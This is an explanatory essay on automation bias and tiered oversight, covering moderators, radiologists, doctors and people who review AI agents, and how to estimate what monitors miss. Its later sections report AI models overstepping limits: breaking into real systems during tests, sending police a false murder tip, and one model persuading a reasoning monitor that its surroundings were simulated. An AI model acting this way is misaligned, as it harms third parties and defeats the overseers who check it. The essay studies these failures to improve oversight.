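| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The "maybe" flag roughly tripled the chance that someone would revert an edit. (The figures for "very likely" are less certain because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that score.) This increase measures how much the flag influenced moderators, but not whether it led them into error. If the extra reverts at the lowest threshold were right, moderators were leaving up about 12 damaging edits in every 100 just below it, which would be errors of omission. If they were wrong, the flag caused about 12 mistaken reverts in every 100 edits just above it, which would be errors of commission.

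To tell whether omission or commission was the larger problem, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third person undid a revert. For editors without accounts, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the "likely" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and at the "very likely" threshold, from 3.33% to 2.92%. This suggests that omission is the larger problem, but the evidence is weak because the same flag may have influenced the third person.

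The flags sometimes replaced a cruder shortcut, which was to judge an edit by whether the editor had an account. Just below the "maybe" threshold, moderators reverted 13.5% of edits by people without accounts but only 4.6% by people with them. Just above it, the gap was much smaller, at 19.2% and 14.3%. Among people with accounts, however, the flag widened the gap between those with and without a profile page. These results apply only to edits near a threshold, and a flag may matter less for edits that are plainly fine or plainly vandalism.

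An experiment that showed moderators a classifier's verdict on a random half of posts would measure automation bias more directly. *BiasX* (2023) describes a similar controlled experiment in which crowdworkers judged 30 posts, but it varied whether they saw an explanation of the stereotype a post implied, not whether they saw a verdict. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from labelled examples that a toxicity classifier had misjudged. A platform could use the same method to find posts on which its moderators should overrule the classifier.

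### Telling bias from good judgment

People who follow an accurate machine will usually be right. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The readers may well have missed some cancers because the software did not flag them, but it helped them find more than it caused them to miss.

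People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and randomly assigned some of them access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test which.

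An agreement rate can't reveal automation bias. Suppose a monitor is right about 95 cases in 100. A reviewer who copies it agrees with it 100 times, and a reviewer who is always right agrees 95 times. The two reviewers differ only on the five cases the monitor got wrong, so a test of automation bias needs many such cases.

Measuring automation bias requires knowing what each person would have decided alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong one. That count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

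Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording a first answer. They gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the doctors saw a language model's answer and its sources, judged whether any source supported it, and could change their own answer. None of the model's mistakes were planted. The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

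Doctors who were wrong when the model was right switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer 64.6% of the time. Always copying the model would give rates of 100% and 0%, while always ignoring it would give 0% and 100%. The doctors therefore had some ability to tell when the model was right, but it depended heavily on the sources.

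| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. When a question is hard, a wrong answer may also be more likely to have plausible sources, and doctors would be less sure of themselves anyway. Even so, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer looks more dangerous than no citation.

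### Remedies

Some experiments have found that requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance. But all the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model disagreed. The order may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A first answer is still worth recording because it lets an organisation measure how often advice changes people's minds and in which direction, but the reviewer then has to study every case in full.

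Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In the most detailed comparison, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was more accurate than the AI's.

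Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance, each with a different group of raters. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best on those 280 sentences. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower accuracy where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Raters can check evidence for themselves, but they tend to agree with a verdict when it comes with an argument.

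Showing raters a confidence score with the AI's verdict did not help either. They still over-relied on the AI, although the scores were fairly accurate and the AI was unsure about all of these sentences. The scores were more useful for deciding which sentences to escalate. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people decided the other 280, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also had the quoted evidence. The researchers picked the confidence threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

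The effects of the displays also changed with practice. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

Training seems to help more with wrong flags than with missing ones. In the experiment with two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible reason is that people warned about bad flags have cause for suspicion whenever they see a flag, but nothing prompts them to question an unflagged case.

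There is weaker evidence that holding people accountable reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case more pressure from a manager would not make others like them.

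### People who supervise AI agents

Practice on known errors looks more promising, and Dissanayake and colleagues tested something like it with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and code that passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had really performed.

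Participants caught 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Everyone received the feedback, so there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. A visible failure also made people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that practice errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert.

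Participants seldom knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent on the task was a better sign of a miss, since they averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

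A clearer display can make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. One display listed the agent's steps, and the other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants identified wrong answers faster with the checklist (in about 230 seconds rather than 271), but their accuracy barely changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

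Twelve participants are too few to show whether accuracy really improved. The checklist could plausibly explain the rise in misplaced confidence, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent marked a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

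Reported incidents follow a similar pattern. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 152 cases in which an error went unnoticed, and in 114 of them the agent had delivered something that looked correct. In one case, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A collection of known incidents can't show how often errors go unnoticed, and it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

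A person may therefore add little as a second check on an AI monitor. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers did not see the classifier's decisions, and they might have stopped even fewer commands if they had known it had allowed them.

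Habit probably plays a part too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a wish to keep moving. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 prompts. Claude Code users push back more when they have a larger question to consider, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with the dangerous step inside a plan.

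## Checking the cases that were never escalated

Anthropic had planted all 1,053 dangerous commands, so it knew how many its testers and its classifier had missed. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the harmful actions to check against. Reviewers who work through a monitor's flags can learn its conversion rate but not its detection rate. In the example of 100,000 actions a day, they would confirm 18 harmful actions among roughly 1,000 flags. Those 18 would be 90% of the total if the agents had taken 20 harmful actions that day, but only 9% if they had taken 200, and the reviewers couldn't tell which from the flags alone.

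To tell the two apart, an organisation has to check the cases that the first tier closed. It can wait for later outcomes, read a random sample of those cases, count successful appeals, or plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Medicine has the best data on later outcomes. If radiologists clear a woman's mammogram and she is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening, doctors call it an interval cancer. Researchers can count these cancers without rereading any of the mammograms.

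Sweden's MASAI trial tested an escalation rule by comparing AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms with low and intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, who also had the software's help in reading the images. If a double reading takes twice the work of a single one, the 44% cut in workload means that only about 12% of mammograms in the AI group had two readers. The danger was that a radiologist working alone would miss cancers that a second would have caught.

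Sánchez gives the results for the 105,934 women in the trial.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With the software, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

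With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial is therefore good evidence that removing most second readings did not cause many more misses, but it doesn't show that the new system reduced misses.

The higher detection rate is weaker evidence of fewer misses than it appears. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers at screening would still have raised the detection rate to 78%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and any that would never have harmed the patient raise the rate without preventing any harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were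 small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Some interval cancers grow after a mammogram that was truly clear, so not every one is a miss. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) went back to the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who later had interval cancers. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into those that were clear, those with minimal signs, and those on which the first readers had missed the cancer. Anyone who knows that a patient has cancer may see signs that an ordinary reader could not have been expected to notice, so a fairer audit would mix these mammograms with those of healthy women. Counting interval cancers also leaves out some misses, because a slow-growing tumour that the readers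 overlook may be found at the next screening and counted as a success.

Later outcomes also take time to appear. A screening programme waits about two years to count its interval cancers, and a developer may have replaced an AI monitor several times by then. Some harm by AI agents would surface much sooner, since users would complain about a deleted database within hours. But a customer list that an agent copied to the wrong place might never be discovered.

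A faster method is to have an independent reader check the cases that others have closed. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. If the software's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. This found cancers without waiting for symptoms, but any cancer that both radiologists and the software overlooked stayed hidden.

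### How large a random sample has to be

Checking a random sample of closed cases needs no delay and no second machine, but it works badly when harm is rare. Suppose the monitor broke down completely and flagged none of the 20 harmful actions among the day's 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 actions would contain an average of 0.2 harmful ones, and would have an 82% chance of containing none.

When the monitor is working, two of about 99,000 closed actions are harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 148,000 closed actions to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. At five minutes each, that would take one person roughly six years.

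A clean sample is also less reassuring than it sounds. If *n* randomly chosen cases include no harmful ones, the highest rate of harm still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / *n*.

For a sample of 1,000 this is 0.3%, so the monitor could be missing nearly 300 harmful actions a day.

The team can find more misses by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose one of the two missed actions is usually among the 2,000 closed actions with the highest scores. By reading 1,000 of those a day, the team would find a miss about every other day, 25 times as often as by reading 1,000 drawn at random from all closed actions. To estimate the total number of misses, the team counts each one it finds as 1 divided by its chance of being sampled, so a miss from this group counts as two.

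The team still has to read some of the other 97,000 actions, because a harmful one that the monitor scored as perfectly safe may reveal a whole class of mistakes. If the team reads 100 a day, though, one miss counts as 970 in that day's estimate. Each miss is worth investigating, but it is little use for calculating a rate until the team has months of data.

### Prevalence and appeals

Social media platforms use random samples to estimate prevalence, usually defined as the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta and YouTube, for example, sample views and have reviewers judge the posts or videos that people saw. If five of 10,000 sampled views show rule-breaking content, the estimated prevalence is 0.05%, though the true figure could be from about 0.02% to 0.12%.

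Sampling views gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that ten people saw. That is sensible for measuring how much bad material users encounter, but it is of little use for assessing a threat that circulates in a small group.

Prevalence also differs from the detection rate, which is the share of violations the platform catches. Prevalence falls if the platform catches more violations, users post fewer, or the company narrows its rules. To estimate the detection rate, the platform would have to sample posts instead of views. If the sample suggested that 500,000 violations from a given month were still up, and the platform had correctly removed two million others, its detection rate would be 80%.

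Appeals take less work than sampling because users choose the cases, but that choice distorts the results. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 30% of the people whose posts were removed by mistake appeal, along with 5% of the others, there will be 75 appeals, and 30 of them will deserve to succeed. If only those 30 succeed, the success rate will be 40%, even though 10% of the removals were mistakes. If the platform makes appeals harder to file, fewer will succeed even if moderators make as many mistakes as before.

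Appeals are also much better at revealing false alarms than misses. Someone whose joke is removed has a reason to complain. When a threat stays up, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, and its target may report it, but only after seeing it. Similarly, users of AI agents will notice a blocked command sooner than a harmful one that ran without an alert.

### Meta's language-model reviewers

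Good checks on closed cases matter more when a platform changes who closes them. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that the company would rely less on the firms that supply its human moderators and more on language models. These models had already replaced about half of human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

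Meta bases its case for the change on its own tests. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations.

Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account. They said that the systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

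Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on posts in English and 20 on posts in other languages. If the models make 57 in English and 30 in other languages, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes outside English rise by half. The employees also see the mistakes that reach someone inside the company, which are a poor guide to how the models perform on average.

Meta reports percentage reductions in errors without giving the starting error rates. A 13% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. The results also depend on who decided which answers were mistakes. If those people had seen the model's verdict, they would have accepted some of its errors as correct. A test on stored posts also can't show what happens when a depleted team has to handle the appeals.

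Outsiders have little evidence so far. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The recorded monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group can count only the takedowns it hears about, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. The figures also don't separate mistaken takedowns from correct ones.

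A random sample would settle much of this, and it would need far fewer cases than a search for harmful agent actions because reviewers' mistakes are common. Meta could give an outside panel 1,000 random decisions in each major language, without showing it the models' verdicts. If 10% of the decisions were wrong, the panel could measure the rate to within about two percentage points. The sample would need to include both posts the models left up and posts they removed. Europe's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report error rates for automated moderation and requires independent audits of the largest ones, so a regulator could reasonably ask for similar figures.

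### What Claude Code's classifier lets through

Anthropic has published more than Meta about what its automated reviewer misses. When Anthropic replaced many of the permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier, users were approving more than 90% of prompts. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Both figures leave out cases that nobody could have noticed.

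The approval rate covers only the prompts that users saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Those users had decided many cases in advance, and a dangerous command in a session without prompts would not count as an approval or a refusal.

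The classifier sets aside the broadest of these rules, but it still doesn't check edits to the user's own project. Anthropic says this is partly because the user can review the recorded changes later in version control. If nobody reviews them, a harmful edit goes unnoticed, as a harmful post does when no one reports it.

Anthropic compared the classifier with manual approval in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

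These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in flagging could produce the gap without any difference in safety. Suppose each arrangement has 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 30 seriously harmful ones in each. If they flag 476 manual sessions in total, the seriously harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 1,250 sessions with the classifier, perhaps because its blocks attract attention, the share is 2.4%, even though the two arrangements are equally harmful. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence for the classifier because every tester faced a dangerous command. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions from each arrangement would help show whether the real-use comparison is fair.

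### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has also looked back through closed cases. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August it discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these included a fourth incident, from January.

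The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

The first stage dismissed 98% of the transcripts by checking for something that any such incident would require. A model can hardly break into a company's website without contacting it. Filtering on a necessary condition is much safer than filtering on suspicion, because even a break-in that looks innocent leaves an address in the transcript. The second stage was harder because it involved judging what the model had done.

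The search found all four known incidents, but four cases make a small test, and the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The test may also overstate the detection rate, because incidents that people have already found tend to be easier to find. Claude was reviewing transcripts of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Having people or another company's model read a sample of the 9.2 million would test for that.

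### The false police tip

A less dramatic failure, from 18 July 2026, came to light in September. An automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

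Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which a model submitted a sensitive form it should not have. The report describes the real-world impact of all its incidents as minimal.

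Anthropic found the tip by reading old test records. Waiting for later outcomes or complaints would have revealed nothing, because the police didn't know about the tip. Their system had marked the email as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it only after Anthropic told them.

It did so on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic had begun its review in July with cybersecurity tests and left the tests it considered lower-risk until last. That order made sense, since a break-in is worse than a false tip that nobody reads, but it meant the company would be slow to discover that it had wrongly judged a category to be safe. If it had set aside a small part of the review for random transcripts from every category, it might have noticed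 sooner that models were submitting forms.

Other agents kept submitting forms during the delay. Novaknown, relaying other outlets' reports, says Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. None was processed. Anthropic stopped the webpage test on the day it found the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

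### Planted test cases

To check whether screeners would notice a real threat, many airports use software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was artificial, whether they stop the bag or let it through. Inspectors also carry dummy weapons through checkpoints, which tests the machine, the screener and the bag search together.

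A team that oversees AI agents can do the same by adding stored harmful actions to the monitor's queue, with a safeguard so that none of them runs. If the monitor and reviewers catch 180 of 200, their detection rate on such cases is probably between 85% and 93%. To collect 200 real harmful actions by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about a million actions, which would take more than 80,000 hours. For each planted case that gets through, the team should also record whether the monitor or the reviewers missed it, since a better monitor won't help if the reviewers are approving the actions it flags.

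The detection rate on planted cases also gives an estimate of how many real ones the system misses. If reviewers confirm 18 harmful actions a day and the system catches 90% of planted ones, there are probably about 20 harmful actions a day, of which the system misses two.

Planted cases give a good estimate of misses only if they are as hard to catch as real ones. Early in 2026, the same version of Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions that overstepped. A team that confirmed 18 harmful actions a day would estimate about one miss a day from the first figure and nearly four from the second. The two sets contained different kinds of action and the second was small, so the gap doesn't prove that artificial cases are always easier. But people who write test cases tend to make the harm obvious, while real overreach often looks like ordinary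 work.

Planting cases can also change the reviewers. People miss fewer targets when they expect to see them, so a screener who sees several artificial guns a week will probably be more alert to a real one. This helps as long as the tests continue. If a team plants cases for only one week each quarter, the results will overstate how well reviewers do in the other twelve weeks.

Reviewers and developers may also learn the test set. Anthropic guarded against this when it hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to write attacks on the classifier. Apollo shared some of the successful ones and kept others secret. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it used to catch. Across the shared and secret attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the secret attacks is more convincing because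 Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to them.

A test set can't cover a failure that nobody has imagined. In the webpage experiment, someone planting cases would probably have chosen the purchases and logins that the instructions prohibited, not a false witness statement. Random samples take a lot of work to review, but they can uncover new kinds of harm, and each discovery can then become a planted case. Anthropic reused three of the break-ins in this way, replaying them to its current monitors. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked two of them. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed the most serious one because the model had written an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it.

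## Which findings transfer to AI oversight

Most evidence on escalation rules comes from studies of doctors, patients and moderators. AI developers can rely on a finding from a clinic or a platform only if whatever caused it is also present when a monitor screens an agent's actions. Philosophers of science call this the problem of extrapolation. Two of them, Nancy Cartwright and Daniel Steel, have proposed solutions that don't require the two settings to look alike.

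### A test for transfer

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment establishes only the first. Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave children extra food and taught mothers how to feed them better, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although mothers had learned some of the lessons.

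In Bangladesh, families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in a sizeable minority of households a mother-in-law was in charge, so the programme had taught people who didn't control the food. By supplying food along with the lessons, the planners had tried to provide what Cartwright calls support factors, the other conditions a policy needs to work. She attributes the failure instead to describing the cause too concretely. The project's food helped in India because it was additional food, which was the part worth copying.

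Adding a second reviewer catches more bad cases when that reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Another copy of the same model may repeat them.

Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) proposes a way to check for such gaps. As Russo (2009) sums it up in *Comparative process tracing*, researchers learn how the mechanism works where the evidence comes from, then compare it with the mechanism in the new setting at the points where the two are most likely to differ. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers therefore compared how rats and humans break the toxin down.

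Researchers can judge whether a toxin that causes cancer in animals also does so in humans without comparing every step of the process. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that if the toxin can cause cancer only through one late stage, and it still affects that stage in humans, no earlier difference between the species can have blocked it. In tiered oversight, the reviewer's decision is such a stage. Tiredness, a missing document or too much trust in a monitor can let a harmful action through only by changing what the reviewer decides. Planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewer approves therefore tests for all three at once, though it won't show which one caused an approval.

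The method has a well-known difficulty, the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that a mechanism operates in a new setting, researchers may have to study that setting so closely that they no longer need the old evidence. This problem is less serious for AI oversight because developers can test many things directly. For example, a team can try five thresholds on stored actions in an afternoon. The older fields are most useful for slow, organisational questions that a quick experiment can't answer, such as what happens over ten years of drift or what managers will do when their jobs depend on a metric.

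Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is even harder. Khosrowi gives the example of free bed nets. Until residents of a district have the nets, no data can show whether they will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. But researchers can test parts of the causal chain, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and ask residents what they would do. A team planning oversight for next year's agents is in a similar position.

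To test whether a finding transfers, we name the mechanism behind it in general terms, list what that mechanism needs to operate, and check whether AI oversight provides those things.

### What adapts to the rule

Findings from before a measure may not hold after it if the measure changes the mechanism it acts on. Steel calls such a measure a structure-altering intervention. A tumour doesn't change when NICE lowers its referral threshold, but some people who post online respell their words to avoid a filter. An AI model can also change if its developer trains it on the monitor's verdicts. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning was a structure-altering intervention, because the model came to mention fewer of its shortcuts without taking fewer.

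Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that there is a slower route to the same result in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. Tired users approve plans that read smoothly, so training would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these would make later users less careful. They have not observed this effect, but it requires only careless approvals and a developer who learns from them. Keeping approvals and monitor verdicts out of training prevents the model from adapting in this way, although an agent can still look for another route after a refusal.

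### Reviewers that share mistakes

Suppose 100 doctors each see one patient with an unusual disease, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. They will miss about ten cases, and almost never all 100. Now suppose a monitor has a one-in-ten chance of having a blind spot for a certain kind of harmful action. If it screens 100 such actions, it will also miss ten on average, but in practice it will miss either all of them or none. One correction can then fix every copy of the monitor at once, which isn't possible with doctors.

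Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers when the researchers already knew which was better. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges together provide about as much information about an error rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In the main test, ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

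At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad cases would miss the same bad case about six times as often as two independent reviewers would. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong key. Choosing less similar judges doesn't fully solve the problem. Errors by leading models and by smaller, freely downloadable ones were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, but a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the additional judges were wrong too often.

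*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to an escalation rule. A cheap model graded essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, and passed its uncertain verdicts to a language model that cost many times as much. When one of the cheap models was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Escalation saved a great deal of money, but even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive language models did no better as the second tier.

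The human graders may have followed conventions that nobody told the models, which would make the models appear to share mistakes. But the result still suggests that escalation helps only if the next tier is right where the one below is wrong. A hospital specialist has scans and biopsies that the GP lacked, while a larger model that reads the same text as a smaller one may have no such advantage. Sometimes more thought about the same material is enough, as in the second stage of Claude Code's classifier.

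The figure is more extreme in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on 568 questions, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from other research, and a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong together, so the gap might be smaller if people answered the same questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that models that make the same consistent mistake don't contradict one another. A team therefore can't find shared errors just by looking for disagreement, and needs cases whose answers come from a source other than the models.

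### What the reviewer knows

A GP usually refers a patient to someone who knows more about the disease, but a person who reviews an AI agent may know less than the agent about the task. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an AI agent assessed how urgently patients monitored at home needed attention. In 17 cases it rated the danger at least two levels higher than most human reviewers had. Two doctors then graded those cases again, and one judged the agent's rating defensible in 15 and the other in 16. "Defensible" is a fairly low standard, and the doctors did not recheck cases in which the agent might have rated the danger too low. Still, an organisation that treated the majority human rating as correct would have counted about 15 defensible warnings as false alarms.

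Often there isn't one right answer. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. They disagreed about how much risk to accept, which expertise can't settle. Because the reviewers were simulated, the result doesn't show how much real reviewers would disagree.

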